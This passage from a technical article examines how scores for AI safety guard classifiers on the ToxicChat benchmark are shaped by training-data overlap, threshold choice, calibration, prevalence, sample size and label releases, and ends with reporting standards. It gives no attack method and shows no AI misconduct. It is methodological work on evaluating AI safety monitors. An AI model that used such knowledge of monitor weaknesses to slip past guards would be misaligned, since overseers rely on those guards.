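| ToxicChat-T5-Large, MD-Judge | trained on the training half |
| GuardReasoner | trained on the training half, mixed with three other datasets |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | used the training half as a model for its own examples, excluded the test half |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | at least 3.2% of the full dataset found in its training data |
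| WildGuard | none declared, but includes prompts that LMSYS collected |
| Llama Guard | released version not trained on ToxicChat |
| ShieldGemma | none declared; synthetic data and Anthropic's harmlessness data |
| Qwen3Guard | public datasets not named |

Training on ToxicChat does not guarantee a high score. Liu and colleagues trained GuardReasoner on a mixture of ToxicChat's training half and the much larger training sets of WildGuard, Aegis and BeaverTails. Islam and Surdeanu list the largest GuardReasoner at 74.8%. The larger LEG model, trained on ToxicChat alone, scores 78.6% even though it is about a twenty-sixth of that GuardReasoner's size. The mixture may have pulled GuardReasoner towards the definitions of harm used in the other datasets.

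A developer can also acquire related data without using ToxicChat by reusing WildGuard's training set, as the developers of PolyGuard, HiveTraceGuard-Pro and other guards have done. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Roblox added all of WildGuard's training queries to the starting set for its own guard. Unless the developers filtered them out, these guards were also trained on the 1,888 prompts from real users that raised WildGuard's score by ten points.

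## How threshold, policy, prevalence and sample size move a score

Suppose a guard catches 80% of toxic prompts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Its F1 is about 65% on ToxicChat's full test half, 75% on the human-labelled part, and 86% on a sample with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic prompts. Other choices can move a score much further. Two teams have published F1 scores of 79.9% and 32% for the same model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

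### How Perspective could score both 5.3% and 0.532

Perspective API had an F1 of 5.3% in the test by Lin and colleagues, but an AUPRC of 0.532 in Meta's test, not far below Llama Guard's 0.626. The scores can differ this much because F1 measures performance at a single threshold, while AUPRC measures how well the classifier ranks all the prompts. At a threshold of 0.7, Perspective flagged only 11 prompts. Its F1 did not depend on how it ranked the other 5,072, but AUPRC depends almost entirely on that part of the ranking.

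*GradSafe* allows a cleaner comparison because it calculated AUPRC and F1 in the same test. Perspective's AUPRC was 0.487. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 54 of 366 toxic prompts and its F1 was 23.8%. Even with perfect precision, those 54 prompts could add only 54/366, or 0.15, to the AUPRC, so at least 0.34 came from toxic prompts that scored below 0.5. Precision at those prompts' positions in the ranking averaged at least 40%, compared with 7% for random guessing.

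An AUPRC also sets a minimum for the optimal F1. If no threshold gives an F1 above f, then:

$$\text{AUPRC} \le f + \frac{f^2}{2}\ln\frac{2-f}{f}$$

This equation is the solved form of the integral used earlier to check Google's ShieldGemma table. Solving it for f gives the last column below. GradSafe-Zero, the paper's own detector, compares the gradients a prompt produces in Llama 2 with those produced by known unsafe prompts.

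| *GradSafe*'s test | AUPRC | F1 at the setting used (%) | Lowest optimal F1 the AUPRC allows (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API, threshold 0.5 | 0.487 | 23.8 | 38 |
| OpenAI endpoint, true-or-false flag | 0.604 | 24.6 | 47 |
| Llama Guard, written verdict | 0.635 | 51.7 | 50 |
| GradSafe-Zero, threshold 0.25 | 0.755 | 70.7 | 60 |

Llama Guard leads OpenAI's endpoint by 27 points of F1 but only 0.031 of AUPRC. Most of the F1 gap therefore comes from a difference in settings. The formula's minimum is also conservative. It gives 49% for the endpoint in LMSYS's retest, well below the measured F1 of 61.4%.

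Perspective scored 5% and the first Llama Guard about 60%, but Perspective could have reached at least 38% with a lower threshold and all six of its attribute scores. At least 33 of the roughly 55 points between them therefore don't reflect a better ability to recognise toxic prompts. A developer who used the suggested threshold in 2023, and had no labelled prompts for finding a better one, would still have seen the full difference.

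Choosing the threshold on the test data inflates a score, but perhaps not by much. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compared guards at the threshold where each flagged at most 5% of safe items, then repeated the comparison with thresholds chosen on separate items. No guard's detection rate changed by more than 1.2 points. The test used about 1,480 harmful requests, four times as many as ToxicChat's test half, so the effect on ToxicChat could be larger. Comparing one guard's optimal F1 with another's F1 at a fixed threshold is a much bigger problem, as ShieldGemma 2B's drop from 70.4% to 6.9% shows.

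### Why 0.5 is often the wrong threshold

A guard's probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested this for six prompt guards on ToxicChat's 2,853 human-labelled test prompts. They sorted the verdicts into 15 bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE):

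$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

B is the set of prompts in bin m, and N is the total number of prompts. The researchers also tried several corrections, two of which are in the table.

| Guard | ECE on ToxicChat (%) | After temperature scaling (%) | After contextual calibration (%) | Probability of "unsafe" for a blank prompt (%) |
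|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis Permissive | 8.2 | 14.9 | 9.2 | 46.9 |
| Llama Guard | 11.0 | 11.3 | 7.4 | 24.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 15.9 | 15.8 | 22.8 | 1.1 |
| WildGuard | 19.8 | 19.1 | 39.0 | 0.5 |
| Aegis Defensive | 20.5 | 25.2 | 9.5 | 70.6 |

Temperature scaling adjusts a constant like the T in ShieldGemma's formula. It doesn't change how prompts are ranked or how they are classified at a threshold of 0.5, so F1 at that threshold and AUPRC stay the same. Liu, Huang and colleagues fitted the constant on XSTest, which did little to improve calibration on ToxicChat.

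Contextual calibration does change verdicts. The tester gives the guard a blank prompt and divides each answer's probability by the probability it had there. If the guard gives "unsafe" a probability of b for the blank prompt and p for a real one, it now flags the real prompt when:

$$\frac{p}{b} > \frac{1-p}{1-b} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > b$$

The method therefore replaces the threshold of 0.5 with b. For Aegis Defensive, the threshold rises to 0.706 and the ECE falls by half, which fits its tendency to flag too many of ToxicChat's harmless prompts. For WildGuard, the threshold drops to 0.005 and the ECE doubles, presumably because it then flags far too much. Averaged over seven datasets, contextual calibration was the best correction for most of the guards, but on ToxicChat it helped only two of the six.

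A low ECE is not enough to make a guard useful. On these 2,853 prompts, a guard that answered "safe" every time with 87% confidence would have an ECE of almost zero and miss every unsafe prompt.

By the rule that governs Qwen3Guard's two modes, the best F1 threshold for perfectly calibrated probabilities is half the optimal F1, not 0.5. For a guard that can reach an F1 of 70%, that threshold is 0.35. Guards that give harmful prompts very low probabilities need an even lower one. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test in Southeast Asian languages, found that F1 for ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 peaked at a threshold near 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose.

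Some newer guards leave little room to adjust the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict and found that 99.8% of its scores were zero or one. When limited to flagging 1% of safe content, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall. The study did not use ToxicChat, but it suggests that a reasoning guard's AUPRC may add little information beyond its ordinary verdicts.

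### Prevalence

F1 depends on how many non-toxic prompts a test set contains for each toxic one. If that number is w, R is recall and FPR is the share of non-toxic prompts flagged, then:

$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1 + R + w\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

The table applies this to the guard with 80% recall and 95% specificity. The first three test sets contain 366 toxic prompts, and the guard catches about 293 of them.

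| Test set | Non-toxic prompts | False alarms | Precision (%) | F1 (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sample | 366 | 18 | 94 | 86 | 88 |
| Human-labelled part, 2,853 prompts | 2,487 | 124 | 70 | 75 | 93 |
| Full test half, 5,083 prompts | 4,717 | 236 | 55 | 65 | 94 |
| Traffic with 1% toxic prompts | 99 per toxic prompt | 5 per toxic prompt | 14 | 24 | 95 |

F1 falls from 86% to 24% while the guard's error rates stay the same. Accuracy rises slightly, because this guard misclassifies a smaller share of harmless prompts than of toxic ones. *ToxiFrench* (2025), which introduces a French toxicity dataset, similarly warns that accuracy on its half-toxic benchmark is a misleading guide to accuracy on the full dataset, which is less than 5% toxic.

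For a guard like this one, F1 usually differs by less than these nine or ten points between the two versions of ToxicChat's test half, because most guards probably flag fewer than 5% of the extra prompts, which Perspective rated least toxic. If this guard flagged none of them, its F1 would be 75% on both versions.

Prevalence can also change which guard scores higher. *IntentionReasoner* found that WildGuard misses fewer toxic prompts than Aegis Permissive but raises more false alarms. If those error rates were the same in every sample, WildGuard would score 92% to Aegis Permissive's 79% on a balanced sample and 76% to 75% on the human-labelled part, but 65% to 71% on the full half. The two would tie at a prevalence of about 11%. That crossing point is uncertain because Aegis Permissive was already ahead on the human-labelled part in the WildGuard developers' test.

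F1 also fixes the relative cost of the two kinds of error, which operators may want to set for themselves. In *Safety-Flag*, Yibo Hu calculated the expected cost per item as:

$$\text{cost} = (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR} + \pi\lambda\,(1-R)$$

Here π is the prevalence and λ is how many false alarms one missed item is worth. When misses and false alarms counted equally and prevalence was 5% or less, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest weighted error of the general-purpose models, although it missed 54% of harmful items. When a miss counted ten times as much as a false alarm, models with lower miss rates did better in most cases. Hu's data did not include ToxicChat, but the formula works for any guard whose recall and specificity are known.

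### Sample size

ToxicChat's test half has thousands of prompts but only 366 toxic ones, or 362 in the later release. For a measured recall of 70%, the 95% interval is:

$$0.70 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{366}} \approx 0.70 \pm 0.047$$

A different set of 366 toxic prompts from the same traffic could therefore easily have given a recall of 66% or 74%. For the 91 jailbreaking prompts, the margin is about nine points. Specificity is much more certain, since a score of 95% on 4,717 non-toxic prompts has a margin of about 0.6 points.

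F1 combines both kinds of error, so testers often estimate its interval with a bootstrap. They draw 5,083 prompts at random from the test half, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all. They calculate F1 on that sample and repeat the process, perhaps 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. A quick approximation needs only the counts:

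$$\text{standard error of } F_1 \approx F_1(1-F_1)\sqrt{\frac{1}{TP}+\frac{1}{FP+FN}}$$

For the example guard on the full test half, this gives an F1 of 65% with a margin of 3.6 points either way.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) shows how easily rankings can fall within that margin.

| Model | F1 on ToxicChat (%) |
|---|---|
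| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal guard | 81.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 75.9 |

An F1 of 80% measured on about 360 toxic prompts has a margin of error of roughly three points. With that margin, the top four are too close to rank, and the 20B guard's lead over the version six times its size is most likely due to chance. The guards' gains of 2.6 and 4.0 points over the models they were built from are more likely to be real, especially since both guards improved, but the scores' separate margins of error aren't enough to confirm them.

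A paired test can, because it uses the fact that both models judged the same prompts. McNemar's test ignores the prompts on which two guards are both right or both wrong. If only the first guard is right on b of the remaining prompts and only the second on c, the test statistic is:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. When b and c are small, testers calculate the exact chance of a split at least that uneven, treating each prompt as a coin toss.

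Suppose one guard catches 256 of the 366 toxic prompts and another catches 260, a one-point lead in recall. If they disagree on 40 toxic prompts, the split is 22 to 18, the test statistic is 0.4 and the p-value is about 0.53. Even in the best case for the second guard, where it catches everything the first one does and four more, the p-value is 0.125. A one-point lead in recall on ToxicChat therefore can't be statistically significant, however similar the two guards are.

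A five-point lead in recall, or 18 more toxic prompts caught, may be statistically significant, depending on how often the two guards disagree. The p-value is 0.02 if they disagree on 60 toxic prompts and 0.07 if they disagree on 100. Without both guards' verdicts on each prompt, a reader would need a lead of between six and seven points to call the difference significant.

McNemar's test compares two guards' error rates, not their F1 scores. Non-toxic prompts far outnumber toxic ones and can dominate the result, so it is better to test the two groups separately. For F1, a tester can bootstrap the difference by scoring both guards on each resampled set of prompts and checking whether the interval for the difference includes zero. Both methods require each guard's verdict on every prompt, which few papers publish. They also account only for sampling error, so an interval can be narrow but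 centred on the wrong value if the labels are wrong or the guard received an unsuitable policy.

### Policy and labels

The two F1 scores reported for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b are unusually far apart. OpenAI got 79.9% with a short policy that its staff wrote for the test by adapting internal ones. *CourtGuard* reports 32% on a sample of 270 ToxicChat items. That sample has a larger share of harmful items than ToxicChat as a whole, which should raise F1, so prevalence can't explain the lower score.

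The difference is mainly in recall. *CourtGuard* reports 66% accuracy and 32% F1 for the model, which implies about 22 correct detections, and WildGuard's results on the same sample imply at least 50 harmful items. The model's recall was therefore at most about 45%, whereas an F1 of 79.9% requires at least 66%. The sample may be harder than the full test half because it may contain more jailbreak attempts. The mismatches between labels and policies found in the *CourtGuard* audit may also have contributed. The published figures don't separate these possible causes of the 48-point difference in F1.

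Small changes in a prompt can matter too. Yibo Hu reworded the instructions for four general-purpose models on three benchmarks, and the model still tended towards the same kind of error in 11 of 12 cases. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed the tendency in four of 12 cases, all involving the same two models. GuardBench's 25.6-point gain for Mistral 7B came from a much larger rewrite of the policy.

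The choice of label release may account for part of the unexplained rise in Llama Guard's scores. *GradSafe* used the November 2023 labels and measured an AUPRC of 0.635, close to Meta's 0.626. Hu, Piet and colleagues, who probably used the January 2024 labels, measured 0.701. The difference is easy to see when the number of false alarms is nearly the same.

| Llama Guard on the full test half | False alarms | Toxic prompts caught | F1 (%) |
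|---|---|---|---|
| *GradSafe*, November 2023 labels | 50 | 145 of 366 | 52 |
| Hu, Piet and colleagues, probably January 2024 labels | 47 | 180 of 362 | 61 |

A small number of label corrections could produce this gap. The second test flagged 32 more prompts than the first. If both tests ranked the prompts identically and 19 of those 32 were toxic under the old labels, the total number of toxic prompts flagged would be 164, and 16 corrected labels among the flagged prompts would bring it to 180. However, *GradSafe* does not mention the policy when describing its Llama Guard test, so different instructions could also explain the gap.

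Scoring a guard's saved outputs against both releases would isolate the effect of the labels. The Perspective scores that Hartmann and colleagues archived would work well for this, since they are fixed and Perspective takes no policy as input.

Relabelling by a guard's own developers needs more caution. If reviewers decide that 20 of the example guard's 236 false alarms were toxic after all, its F1 on the full half rises from 65% to 68%. If they decide instead that 20 of the 73 prompts it missed were harmless, F1 rises to 67%. Reviewers who check only the disagreements, as HaloGuard's developers did, can raise their guard's score but never lower it, because they don't look for wrong labels that the guard matched. A fair review would also include a random sample of the agreements, and the reviewers would not know the guard's output.

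### What a published score must state

OpenAI's report names its metric and describes its policy in one sentence, but it gives neither the policy's text nor the label release, the split or the number of toxic prompts. Many other reports have similar gaps. For readers to compare a ToxicChat score with another one, its publisher needs to state:

- the label release, the split, and the number of toxic and non-toxic prompts (for example, January 2024, human-labelled test prompts, 362 and 2,491);
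- whether a positive means the toxicity label alone or either of the two labels;
- whether the guard saw only the user's prompt or Vicuna's reply as well;
- the exact version of the model or, for an API without version numbers, the dates of the test;
- the full policy and prompt template, and who wrote them;
- how the tester merged category scores and counted "controversial" or unusable answers;
- the threshold, and which data the tester used to choose it;
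- the numbers of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives, from which readers can recalculate F1 for any prevalence, plus AUPRC if the guard returns usable probabilities;
- a 95% interval and, for any claim that one guard beats another, both guards' outputs for every prompt;
- any ToxicChat data, or closely related data, in the guard's training set;
- which scores the tester measured and which came from another paper.
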